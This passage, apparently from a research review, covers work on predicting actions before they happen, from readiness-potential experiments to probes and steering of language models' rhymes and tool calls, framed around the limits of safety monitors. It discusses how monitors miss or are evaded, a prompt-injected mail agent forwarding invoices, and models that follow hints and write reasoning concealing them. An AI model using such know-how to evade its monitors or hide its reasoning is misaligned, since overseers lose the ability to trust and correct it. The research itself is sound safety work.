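| Press, no stop signal | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Stop signal, press within a second | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Stop signal, movement begun but broken off | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Stop signal, no visible movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

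When the classifier timed the stop signals, 35–39% of trials had both a stop signal and a visible movement, compared with about 3% when the signals were random. The classifier's signals were clearly related to when people would move, but in nearly a third of all trials it missed a press it was supposed to catch. Many of its signals also came too late. When people pressed despite a stop signal, the signal had usually appeared after their calf muscle became active, and a press took only about 0.3 seconds from the start of that muscle activity.

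### The last 200 milliseconds

In the second and third stages, the computer chose 40% of trials at random to be "silent", meaning it recorded when it would have shown a stop signal but left the circle green. These trials, which the table leaves out, show what people did when nothing stopped them. In many of them, the prediction came more than 200 milliseconds before the calf muscle became active, and the person went on to press. When a red signal appeared that early, people hardly ever moved. Because the silent trials were chosen at random, the best explanation is that the signal made people cancel movements they would otherwise have made. A person can therefore still cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun to build.

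When the stop signal appeared in the last 200 milliseconds before movement, people could no longer keep the muscle from activating, though they could often stop before the pedal went down. Schultze-Kraft describes two points of no return, one for starting the movement and a later one for completing it.

The 200-millisecond deadline probably reflects how quickly people can react to a red light, not necessarily when the brain commits to moving. People need around 200 milliseconds to respond to a stop signal, but a command takes only about 25–30 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the calf. A faster way of interrupting people might therefore still work after that deadline.

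Other methods locate the point of no return differently. *Probing for intentions* describes an earlier technique in which people heard beeps at random times and cancelled any movement they were intending to make. This technique put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds. In a later test, the beeps also made people act roughly 300 milliseconds sooner, so the method changed the timing it was meant to measure. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control in a stop signal task* (2024) places the point of no return at a level of force instead of a moment. People could still stop a movement that had begun until the force on a sensor fell below a threshold, after which the movement went ahead.

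Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016) discuss the pedal game in their review, *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*. They expect the point of no return to vary from trial to trial, and think it may be impossible to tell on a single trial whether a person has passed it. They warn against using such predictions to trigger critical actions. They also describe a driving simulator in which a system detected a driver's intention to brake from brain and muscle signals. The system could save about 130 milliseconds, or 3.66 metres of braking distance at 100 km/h. But if the car brakes automatically, the driver loses the chance to reconsider and swerve instead.

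### Scoring an alarm that changed the outcome

When a stop signal is followed by no movement, the classifier may have raised a false alarm in response to noise, or the person may have been about to press and cancelled in time. An observer watching the person's foot can't tell which happened.

This makes it hard to say how accurate the classifier was. In the second stage, stop signals appeared in about 68% of the trials in the table, and about half of those trials included a visible movement. The share of correct alarms could be anywhere from about 51%, if every motionless trial was a false alarm, to 100%, if every one was a cancelled movement. The number of motionless trials doesn't narrow this range, because random stop signals produced almost as many.

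A prediction that someone will press is false if they don't press, but the researchers need to know whether the person would have pressed without the alarm. They can't observe that on any single trial. They also couldn't use the readiness potential as evidence, because the classifier would have detected something like it whenever it raised an alarm, true or false. Instead, they looked for a weakening of certain brain rhythms, which also occurs before movements but comes from different sources in the brain.

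A second classifier, trained on these rhythms, detected preparation before the stop signals with 58.9% accuracy in motionless trials and about 65% in trials with visible movement, compared with 50.5%, which is chance, for random stop signals. So at least some of the motionless trials were probably cancelled movements. If cancelled movements looked the same to this classifier as movements that people began and broke off, about 60% of motionless trials would have been cancellations. But with only ten participants, the data are consistent with any share from about a fifth to all of them.

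Silent trials are a more direct check, since a hidden prediction cannot change what the person does. In a safety setting, however, they would require letting some harmful actions through to test whether the monitor's alarms were right. They also require a time limit, because every silent trial eventually ended in a press. A prediction made three seconds before the press counts as wrong if the limit is one second and right if it is five.

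Alarms that succeed in stopping a movement can also corrupt later training data. If researchers labelled all motionless trials "no movement" and retrained the classifier on them, it would learn to ignore some of the patterns that precede real movements. Schultze-Kraft avoided this by training only on first-stage presses that no stop signal had interrupted.

### Trying to move without the signal

People could also evade the classifier by moving without a detectable readiness potential. In the third stage of the pedal game, participants did no better than before, and the average shape of their readiness potentials did not change. But the researchers had told them that the predictions were based on their previous actions, so they had little reason to try to alter a brain signal.

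Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021), in *Suppress Me if You Can*, gave people a direct chance to do so. A similar question arises about whether language models change their internal states when developers train them under a monitor. The team tested 22 people and analysed 19. Each participant first made 100 pedal presses, which the researchers used to train a classifier on that person's readiness potential. Participants then made 300 more presses and saw a score after each one:

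score = 50 + 15 × (x − μ)/σ

Here x is the classifier's output for the last second before the movement, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its outputs for the first 100 presses. An average readiness potential scored 50, and one a standard deviation smaller scored 35. The researchers asked participants to find a strategy that kept their score low without moving slowly or otherwise abnormally.

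The scores did not fall over the 300 presses. The data were 4.5 times more likely if there was no downward trend than if there was one, which researchers usually call moderate evidence. Participants tried strategies such as relaxing, shifting their attention and changing the speed of their movements, but 14 of the 19 said it was hard or very hard to find one that worked.

Small readiness potentials did occur. In the fifth of presses with the lowest scores, the average signal was less than half its usual size and began only a few hundred milliseconds before the movement. These presses came at a fairly constant rate throughout, so participants apparently could not produce them on demand. A monitor could still miss such a press, even if the person was not trying to hide anything.

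In an experiment by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, 19 people did not learn to shrink the readiness potential within 300 attempts. The researchers conclude that the potential is an involuntary part of voluntary action, over which people have no conscious control, but this is a broader claim than the result supports. They acknowledge that participants may have influenced the potential slightly by shifting their attention. The feedback was also noisy. Reducing the potential by one microvolt lowered the score by only 1.4 points on average, while scores typically varied by about 15 points from press to press, so a participant who found a slightly helpful strategy might not have noticed.

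Longer training might also change the result. Paralysed patients have learned to control other slow brain potentials over weeks or months of training. The researchers also gave participants no advice on which mental strategies to try, to avoid biasing them.

The experiment tested only spontaneous presses, made when a person felt the urge. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues cite earlier work in which the readiness potential was almost absent before movements that people made after weighing their options. A monitor trained on spontaneous presses could therefore miss a deliberate one, even if the person had never learned to suppress the signal.

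## A language model that chooses its rhyme before writing the line

Researchers can record a language model's internal activity before it makes a choice, then alter that activity to see whether the choice changes. Neuroscientists can record a person's brain activity before a choice but can seldom alter it in this way. One of the best-known results from this research on language models concerns rhyme. A model writing the second line of a couplet could add one word after another and find a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyming word first and build the line to reach it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its researchers had guessed that Claude wrote word by word without much forethought.

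### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this guess on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To see how Haiku chose its rhyme, the researchers trained a second network to stand in for part of the model's computation. This network has 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, the invisible character that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers traced these features back to features for the sound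 of "grab it", and forward to the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

They then changed the features and let the model continue. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and also built the sentence differently. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line no longer has the "like a" comparison, because that was there to lead up to "rabbit".

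In another test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both words and added a "green" feature taken from a different poem. They tried this at each token in turn, but it affected the final word only at the newline. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about gray clouds and falling rain, the "green" version was "And all the world is wet and green". The line makes sense and leads up to its last word, but it doesn't rhyme.

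This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, since changing the internal state changed both the final word and the words before it. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tool missed some plans or the model doesn't always plan. They also describe their examples as successes, and their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline, the state there looks more like a leaning towards a few words than a choice of one.

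### Reading the rhyme in other models

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) looked for the same thing in 14 openly available models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

As a control, they first had three models continue 1,200 passages of ordinary text from a large, varied collection, and used linear probes to predict a token some distance ahead from a single activation. A prediction counted as correct if the token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did about as well as a baseline that used only token frequency. If a probe could predict a rhyme from that far away, couplets would have to be a special case.

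In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average. A probe at the newline predicted that word far better than a probe predicted tokens eight positions ahead in ordinary text. It also did better than probes on the first words of the second line, even though those words were closer to the rhyme. In the Gemma-3 family, the newline probe's lead over the probe on the next token grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the largest models showed a clear lead, but those with up to 8 billion parameters did not.

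The word "fright" may be a situation cue, which would explain this result more simply than a plan would. Anyone who reads a first line ending in "fright" can guess that the second will end in a word like "night". The layers may have copied the sound of "fright" to the newline, whether or not the model ever uses the copy.

Ma and Rui tested whether the models used the copy by replacing activations, a method called activation patching. For example, they saved a model's activations on a line ending in "a sudden sense of fear", then ran the model on the same line ending in "fright" and inserted the saved activations at one token. If the model relies on that token for the rhyme, the next line should rhyme with "fear". One successful replacement, at the last word of the line, produced "and hoped that someone would appear".

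The table gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations at every layer. Each figure comes from 100 lines, 20 for each of five pairs of prompts.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. In the other 13 models, replacing it produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the last word stopped mattering around layer 30, just as the newline started to matter. Replacing the newline at the most effective layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. Most of this effect passed through five attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Changing only what those five heads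 carried from the last word to the newline produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, while changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

The 63% is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern by steering 23 models. Adding a rhyme direction at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all of them. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

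The result for Qwen3-32B shows that a property can be decodable without the model using it. A probe can decode the coming rhyme at the newline, but the model gets the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The probe's prediction normally matches the model's rhyme because both depend on that word. After the researchers replaced the newline's activations, a probe there would presumably have predicted the "fear" rhyme, but the model produced that rhyme 1% of the time.

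Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the newline in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word such as "around" at the newline in Gemma 2 2B made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme about six words later. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymed with the original poem. Jacopin then replaced the whole state at the newline with the state from a poem whose previous line ended on a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin reads this as a limit on which models plan rhymes this way, and doesn't claim it refutes the result for the much larger Haiku.

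### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a future word is not enough to show planning. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but it has nothing to plan. They say that a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later, beyond the very next token.
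- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write the words in between so that they suit the planned one.

When a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later. But it would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was, so only the first condition holds.

Their simplest test of both conditions uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only if the model is going to write "accountant" after it. The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the largest did as well with "an". The two smallest always wrote "a". In a similar test with counting, small models worked out the right number but failed to prepare for it,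 writing "there are 1 dog".

In the models with at least 4 billion parameters, features for words like "accountant" affected the choice of article. Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely where the model had got the article wrong. The planned word in this case is only one word past the article.

Couplets gave a weaker result. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. To test the second, they removed the last word from lines written with and without the change and compared how easily the model reached the new rhyme from each. They found no difference. The models seemed to write most of the line with little planning and retrieve the rhyming sound near its end.

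Maar and colleagues conclude instead that models with as few as 1 billion parameters plan. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving a fragment such as "And stood for years, enduring every", and asked the model to complete it. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so something in the rest of the line favoured that rhyme. The poem's subject could explain part of this, since a first line ending in "night" is probably about darkness, and a second line about darkness may lead to "light" without any plan. The test also counts any bias towards the rhyme, even one that comes from the last few words of the fragment, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether a line written for a new rhyme suits it better than the old line did. The two teams agree that the evidence for planning is stronger in larger models.

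Hanna and Ameisen also repeated a probing experiment that Dong and colleagues had presented as evidence of planning. A model read the first sentence of a children's story and had to continue with a sentence that introduced a new animal. A nonlinear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear. On Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1.

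The researchers then replaced the entire state at that token, at every layer, with the state from a story that led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other story's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal did not change. The model mostly did not depend on what the probe had read at that token. It could still use the rest of the prompt, so the opening sentence may have determined the animal.

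### How far ahead depends on the task

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes because a probe's own abilities can distort the result. They trained small models on artificial tasks and compressed each model's activations into a short list of codes. One code summarised the model's processing of the prompt, and another summarised its state just before it produced a later token. The team then measured the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

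When models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's code carried about a fifth as much information about the state ten tokens later as about the state for the next token. The information did not fade in the same way in a path-finding task, where models received a shuffled list of links between numbered points and had to write a route from point 1 to point 2. On short routes, the prompt's code carried more information about the second stop than the first. This may be because the second stop has to connect to the goal, which leaves less doubt about it, or because the model works backwards from the goal. The method compares distances within a task, so it cannot measure how much more planning one task involves than another.

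The puzzles had two correct routes, and the activations also carried information about the one the model did not take. On short routes, the activations of models trained in the usual way carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about a dead end. On long routes, the ratio was 1.45. An agent's activations might likewise represent forwarding an email as an option, even when the agent is about to do something else.

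*Before the Choice* (2026) gives three possible reasons a decoder can recover such unused options. The model may represent how the parts of its environment are related, it may have computed where each option leads, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the options itself.

The last possibility is more serious with more powerful probes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn that a large nonlinear probe can learn a calculation that the language model never performs. In the path-finding task, for example, the activations contain information about the links, so a powerful enough probe could solve the puzzle itself, and researchers could mistake its solution for the model's plan. Nonlinear probes also don't always find more. On the grammar task, two-layer probes given the activations for the whole prompt clearly beat guessing only for the next token.

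Probe scores also depend on how varied the target is. Suppose X takes one of ten values from 1 to 10 with equal probability, Y₁ is always 0, and Y₂ equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that sees X predicts Y₁ perfectly, although X contains no information about it. The same probe makes many errors on Y₂, although the two share

½ × log₂ 10 ≈ 1.66 bits

of information. Accuracy can mislead a safety team in the same way when harmful actions are rare.

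### From a rhyme to a harmful action

A monitor can make good predictions from a state that the model doesn't use, as long as the state and the action remain correlated. The probe at Qwen3-32B's newline would do this for rhymes. However, the correlation may fail on a new kind of input, and a high score on familiar data doesn't rule this out. Editing the state can prevent an action only if the model uses that state. Interventions such as steering can test this for an agent's choice of tool as well as for a rhyme.

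Rhymes are also unusually easy to predict. The prompt determines the sound, the line has an obvious end, and the model has to choose only one word, about eight tokens ahead. An agent's harmful action may come many steps later and depend on text that the agent has not yet read. The mail agent cannot have planned to forward the invoices before it opened the page with the attacker's instruction, so no earlier measurement of its internal states could reveal that plan. The resampling by Kortukov and colleagues suggests that even when the whole prompt is available, the model may not have settled on a decision.

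Finding the plan in one task doesn't show where to look in another. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carried much of the information about the rhyme, but these heads contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan one common task at a time. A monitor that worked on couplets would therefore need separate testing on emails or file deletions.

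Larger models may plan further ahead than the ones in these experiments. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because after each prediction the model continues from the correct text, even if its own choice would have led to a dead end. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output, so a poor early choice can spoil what follows. They expect reinforcement learning to encourage more planning, but they did not test this.

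## A reasoning model's choice to use a tool

Predicting that an agent will call a tool is more useful to a safety monitor than predicting a rhyme. In a reasoning model, such a prediction is also harder to interpret, because the model writes a chain of thought between reading a request and acting on it. A monitor could raise an alarm before the model writes anything if the model has already chosen by then, but if the model chooses while reasoning, an early reading of its internal states can show at most an inclination.

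Esakkiraja and colleagues argue that the choice can come before the reasoning. They studied two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. The first, When2Call, gives the model a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. In about 57% of the test examples, the right response is to call a tool. In 17% it is to say that the available tools can't help, in 14% to ask for missing information, and in 12% to answer directly. The second combines two parts of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one in which a listed tool can handle the request and one in which none can.

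The researchers used linear probes to predict whether the model would call a tool, applying them just before the first reasoning token, at several points during the reasoning, and at its end. Before any reasoning, the best layer's probe had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, then it rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early and final predictions agreed more than 80% of the time, and the final prediction almost always matched what the model did. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed the same drop and recovery, but its early and final predictions agreed less often.

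The reasoning averaged between about 160 and 1,060 tokens, depending on the model and the group of requests. This horizon is far longer than the eight tokens in the couplets.

### Pushing the model towards a tool call

To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector from the activations just before reasoning. They averaged these activations over runs that ended in a tool call, did the same for runs that did not, and took the difference:

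v = μ(call) − μ(no call)

They then added αv to the activations at one layer. A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call, and a negative α pushes it away from one. The table shows how often the strongest push changed the model's action, measured on 100 held-out requests per figure.

| Model and benchmark | Steering prevented a call | Steering induced a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
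| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction for a different yes-or-no choice, whether a statement in a logic exercise is true. Steering with this direction changed no actions in either model.

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool is set_volume. Without steering, the model explains that it cannot play music. With steering, it decides in its reasoning to set the volume to 100 and calls the tool.

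Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the unsteered ones. They agreed on how to classify 161 of the calls that steering induced. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering prevented a call, the steered model rarely invented support and more often hesitated at length or wavered.

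This is good evidence that a chain of thought can adapt to a choice imposed from outside, but weaker evidence about ordinary runs. The researchers induced tool calls only on requests where the unsteered model had made none, often because no tool fitted, so the steered model had few good reasons to give for calling one.

### From decodable to decided

"The call is decodable before the reasoning, so the model has already decided" is a tempting inference, but it needs four claims to hold:

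1. A probe can predict the call from activations before the first reasoning token.
2. The probe detects the model's own choice, and not just a feature of the prompt that goes with it.
3. The state that the probe detects helps to cause the call.
4. That state amounts to commitment, so nearly any reasoning the model went on to write would end in the same action.

The probe scores show only that the call is predictable on these two benchmarks. They may not reflect a choice, because the prompts reveal a lot about whether a call is appropriate. When the tool list is empty, the model has nothing valid to call, and the BFCL requests differ in whether a listed tool suits them. The model has processed the whole prompt before the early reading, so its activations may well represent whether a suitable tool is available. A probe that detected only this would predict the call correctly whenever the model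 responded sensibly.

Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report results for a text comparator given the request and the tool list. Such a test would show how much of the probe's accuracy could be explained by the presence of a suitable tool. If a monitor's probe had learned to recognise a suitable tool, it could not distinguish a mail agent about to leak the invoices from one about to write a harmless summary, because send_email is available in both cases.

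Other experiments do find information about the call itself, beyond whether the model needs a tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four models a calculator for arithmetic problems and a search tool for factual questions, so a relevant tool was always available. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Models often called tools they didn't need or failed to call ones they did, including in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases. Qwen3-8B, for example, used the calculator on 1,526 of the 4,000 problems even though it could reliably solve them without it.

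A probe that perfectly detected whether a model needed the tool would therefore have mispredicted whether the model called it in a quarter to a half of the arithmetic cases. Linear probes could recover both, and the directions for the two were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last prompt token. But the models chose whether to call a tool with their next token, so this result doesn't show that a probe can predict the choice across a long stretch of reasoning.

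*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) found a similar gap across a wider range of tasks. Before six models had written anything, probes predicted whether they needed a tool with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. The smallest model nevertheless made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, so a probe for whether a model needs a tool is a poor forecast of what the model will do if left alone. Sun and colleagues also used their probe to start each response with a sentence for or against using a tool, which cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

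### When one word decides the call

A strong situation cue doesn't rule out an internal choice, because the cue may produce the choice. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built pairs of coding prompts that differed in a single verb, such as "write" or "discuss". They mostly used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off, and kept the pairs in which the verb determined whether the model called a tool. A text comparator given the verbs would predict every call in these pairs.

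The activations still controlled whether the model called a tool. The researchers took the difference in layer 24 activations between the two versions of each prompt, measured at the last prompt token, and averaged it across prompts. Adding this vector produced a call on every held-out "discuss"-type prompt, and subtracting it prevented every call on the "write"-type prompts. The effect was weaker in long telecom-support conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where adding the vector induced a call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have written text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. A random vector of the same length changed the outcome in at most 1.5% of cases.

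If a text comparator matched the probe of Esakkiraja and colleagues, the probe might still be detecting a real choice, but reading the activations would not help a monitor on requests like these.

Gong and colleagues also found that the instructions surrounding a request can create a strong default toward calling a tool. Qwen3-8B gave a tool call a probability of about 85% when a coding request was worded neutrally, but only 0.4% when the request used an "analysis" verb such as "discuss". Most of the default came from the template that shows the model how to format a call. A probe trained under one company's template might therefore do worse under another's, even on the same requests.

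### What the steering test leaves open

The steering results support the claim that the direction affects whether the model calls a tool, and the test with an unrelated direction shows that an arbitrary push does not have the same effect. But the direction comes from runs that also differed in whether a suitable tool was available, so it may partly represent availability. Steering along a direction that represents availability would also produce calls, because the model would treat an unsuitable tool as suitable. The model's use of set_volume to play a song looks much like this. A stricter test would build a second direction from requests with and without a suitable tool, while holding the model's action fixed, and compare the two directions.

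Wu and colleagues steered models from one tool to another, which worked on 56–78% of tool pairs across eight models. They then checked another simple explanation, that a steering direction might only raise the score of the new tool's name at output. In the last layer, the direction seemed to do little more than that. But in the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, it changed more calls than a direction built solely to raise the name's score, so it captured part of the choice earlier in the computation.

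The timing of the choice is harder to establish. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed their vector from activations before the reasoning, but kept adding it while the model wrote. The vector could have biased the reasoning, or the first token after the reasoning, without changing any early decision. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, adding the vector at the highest strength tested induced a call on 62% of requests with reasoning on, but only 29% with reasoning off. If the reasoning only justified a choice already made, turning it off should have made little difference. Adding the vector only at the last prompt token would be a cleaner test of whether the model chooses before it reasons.

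The 80% agreement between early and final probes also doesn't establish commitment. If 57% of runs ended in a call, two unrelated probes that each predicted calls at that rate would agree about 51% of the time, so the early probe clearly carries information. But in up to a fifth of cases, either the early probe was wrong about the model's inclination or that inclination later changed. Researchers would have to resample the reasoning from the same starting point to distinguish these possibilities, as the next section describes.

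In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction of steering, the unsteered model had reasoned longer, on average, about the requests where steering changed its action. On When2Call, the unsteered Qwen3-4B used an average of 537 reasoning tokens for requests where steering prevented a call, compared with 208 for those where it still made the call. Longer reasoning may indicate that the decision was closer and therefore easier to change.

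### The next name or the final answer

A probe can also pick up the word a model is about to write instead of the answer it will eventually give. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished the two by training separate probes on the same activations. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering. In 353 runs that ended in the right answer, the model named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. The researchers read both probes at the token just before that wrong name.

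One probe predicted which candidate the model would name next with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The other predicted the final answer correctly 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, with 86.7% accuracy for the next name and 24.0% for the final answer.

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who tested only that last position could easily conclude that the probe had found a decision.

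Han and colleagues tested whether the answer was present earlier but the probe was too weak to find it. They added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. With this signal at a tenth of its full strength, accuracy on the final answer rose from 22.1% to 31.7%, so the probe could detect quite a faint signal of that kind. The model might still encode its answer in a form that this probe would miss.

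They also replaced the model's state just before one candidate's name with its state from just before another's. The model then wrote the other candidate's name in 70.0% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, about as often as with no intervention. Han and colleagues call this test exploratory and note that the state just before a name has to contain whatever the model needs to write it. Still, the test illustrates how a monitor could correctly predict what an agent is about to mention but be wrong about what it will do, since an agent might name send_email in its reasoning and then reject it.

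This problem affects the readings Esakkiraja and colleagues took at the end of the reasoning more than those they took before it. Before the reasoning, the model usually next writes an opening such as "The user is asking for", so an imminent tool call can't explain the early score. At the end of the reasoning, the model next writes the call or the reply, and the chain of thought has often just stated which. The nearly perfect score at that point is therefore expected, and it gives a monitor almost no extra warning.

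Han and colleagues also found the opposite result in one case. They had Qwen3-8B reason about multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and used a probe with access to activations from all the preceding text. They tested it at every point in the reasoning where the next option the model mentioned differed from its final answer. The probe beat a fixed guess by 63 percentage points for the final answer, but by only 23 for the next mention. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the lead for the final answer was 40 points. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was tracking what the model would answer rather than which answer was correct.

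The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and kinds of probe. To find out which difference mattered, Han and colleagues tested each of two models on two tasks, but their probes for the next mention did not train properly on the puzzles. A steering attempt also failed its check, changing the answer in none of 400 cases. They therefore draw no conclusion about what causes the model's decision, and stress that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing.

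### Predicting that a hint will win

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for an early sign of motivated reasoning, in which a model adopts an answer because of a hint and then writes reasoning that supports it without mentioning the hint. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a line saying that an expert favours option A. They labelled a run as motivated if the model chose the hinted option with the hint but a different option without it.

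Before the model wrote any reasoning, nonlinear probes predicted motivated runs with average AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82. On the narrower task of telling motivated runs from runs in which the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway, they did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the finished reasoning. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

This suggests that a model is often inclined to follow a hint before it begins to justify the hinted answer. It doesn't show how much information the activations provide beyond the prompt, because the probes learned from thousands of labelled examples while GPT-5-nano worked from a written instruction. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't report training a classifier on the text of the hinted questions alone. Such a classifier might have learned to spot difficult questions or plausible wrong options. They also didn't test whether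 the features their probes detected cause the model to follow the hint.

Their study helps explain the dip in the tool-call scores. They trained another probe to recover which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen-3-8B on one set of questions, the best layer's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The hint stayed in the prompt, so the model could still attend to it throughout. A probe that reads one token at a time can therefore fail to detect information that the model can still access. The dip found by Esakkiraja and colleagues need not mean that the model had become less certain of its choice.

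### A choice that forms late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decide whether to speak, for instance to correct a factual error, or stay silent. Their probes could barely predict the model's choice until its reasoning was almost over.

Mendi and Bent compared their activation probe with a text-based predictor built from word frequencies, a check missing from the tool-call study. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of 0.664, and the text-based predictor scored 0.631. Given the uncertainty in both figures, the activations added little or nothing. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

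The researchers also removed a cue that would have inflated the early score. Most of the moments that called for speaking came from constructed scenarios, whereas many of the silent ones came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe trained on the mixture could learn to recognise the type of conversation, so they made their comparisons within each type of scenario. When they later used complete conversations, they found a modest early signal beyond the text, so the choice may not always form so late. The measurements along the reasoning also cover only 196 examples and four positions.

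The reasoning had some effect on the choice. Cutting it short changed many decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those the model made with the full reasoning. The early reasoning therefore influenced a choice that the probes could not yet predict, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was only justifying a decision it had already made.

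Mendi and Bent then trained a version of the same model to give its decision immediately, with no reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt now predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text comparator. The task hadn't changed, but the model now had to choose by the end of the prompt, because its next token was the decision. As with the candidates' names in the puzzles, a high score just before the output is little evidence of how early a monitor could have predicted the choice.

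### Why the results differ

The studies measured different choices, and only one of them compared its early probe with a classifier trained on the same text.

| Study | What the probe predicts | Score before reasoning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether the model calls a tool | AUROC above 0.90 | 0.5 for guessing |
| Mirtaheri and Belkin | Whether a hint changes the answer | AUROC 0.65–0.82 | 0.5 for guessing |
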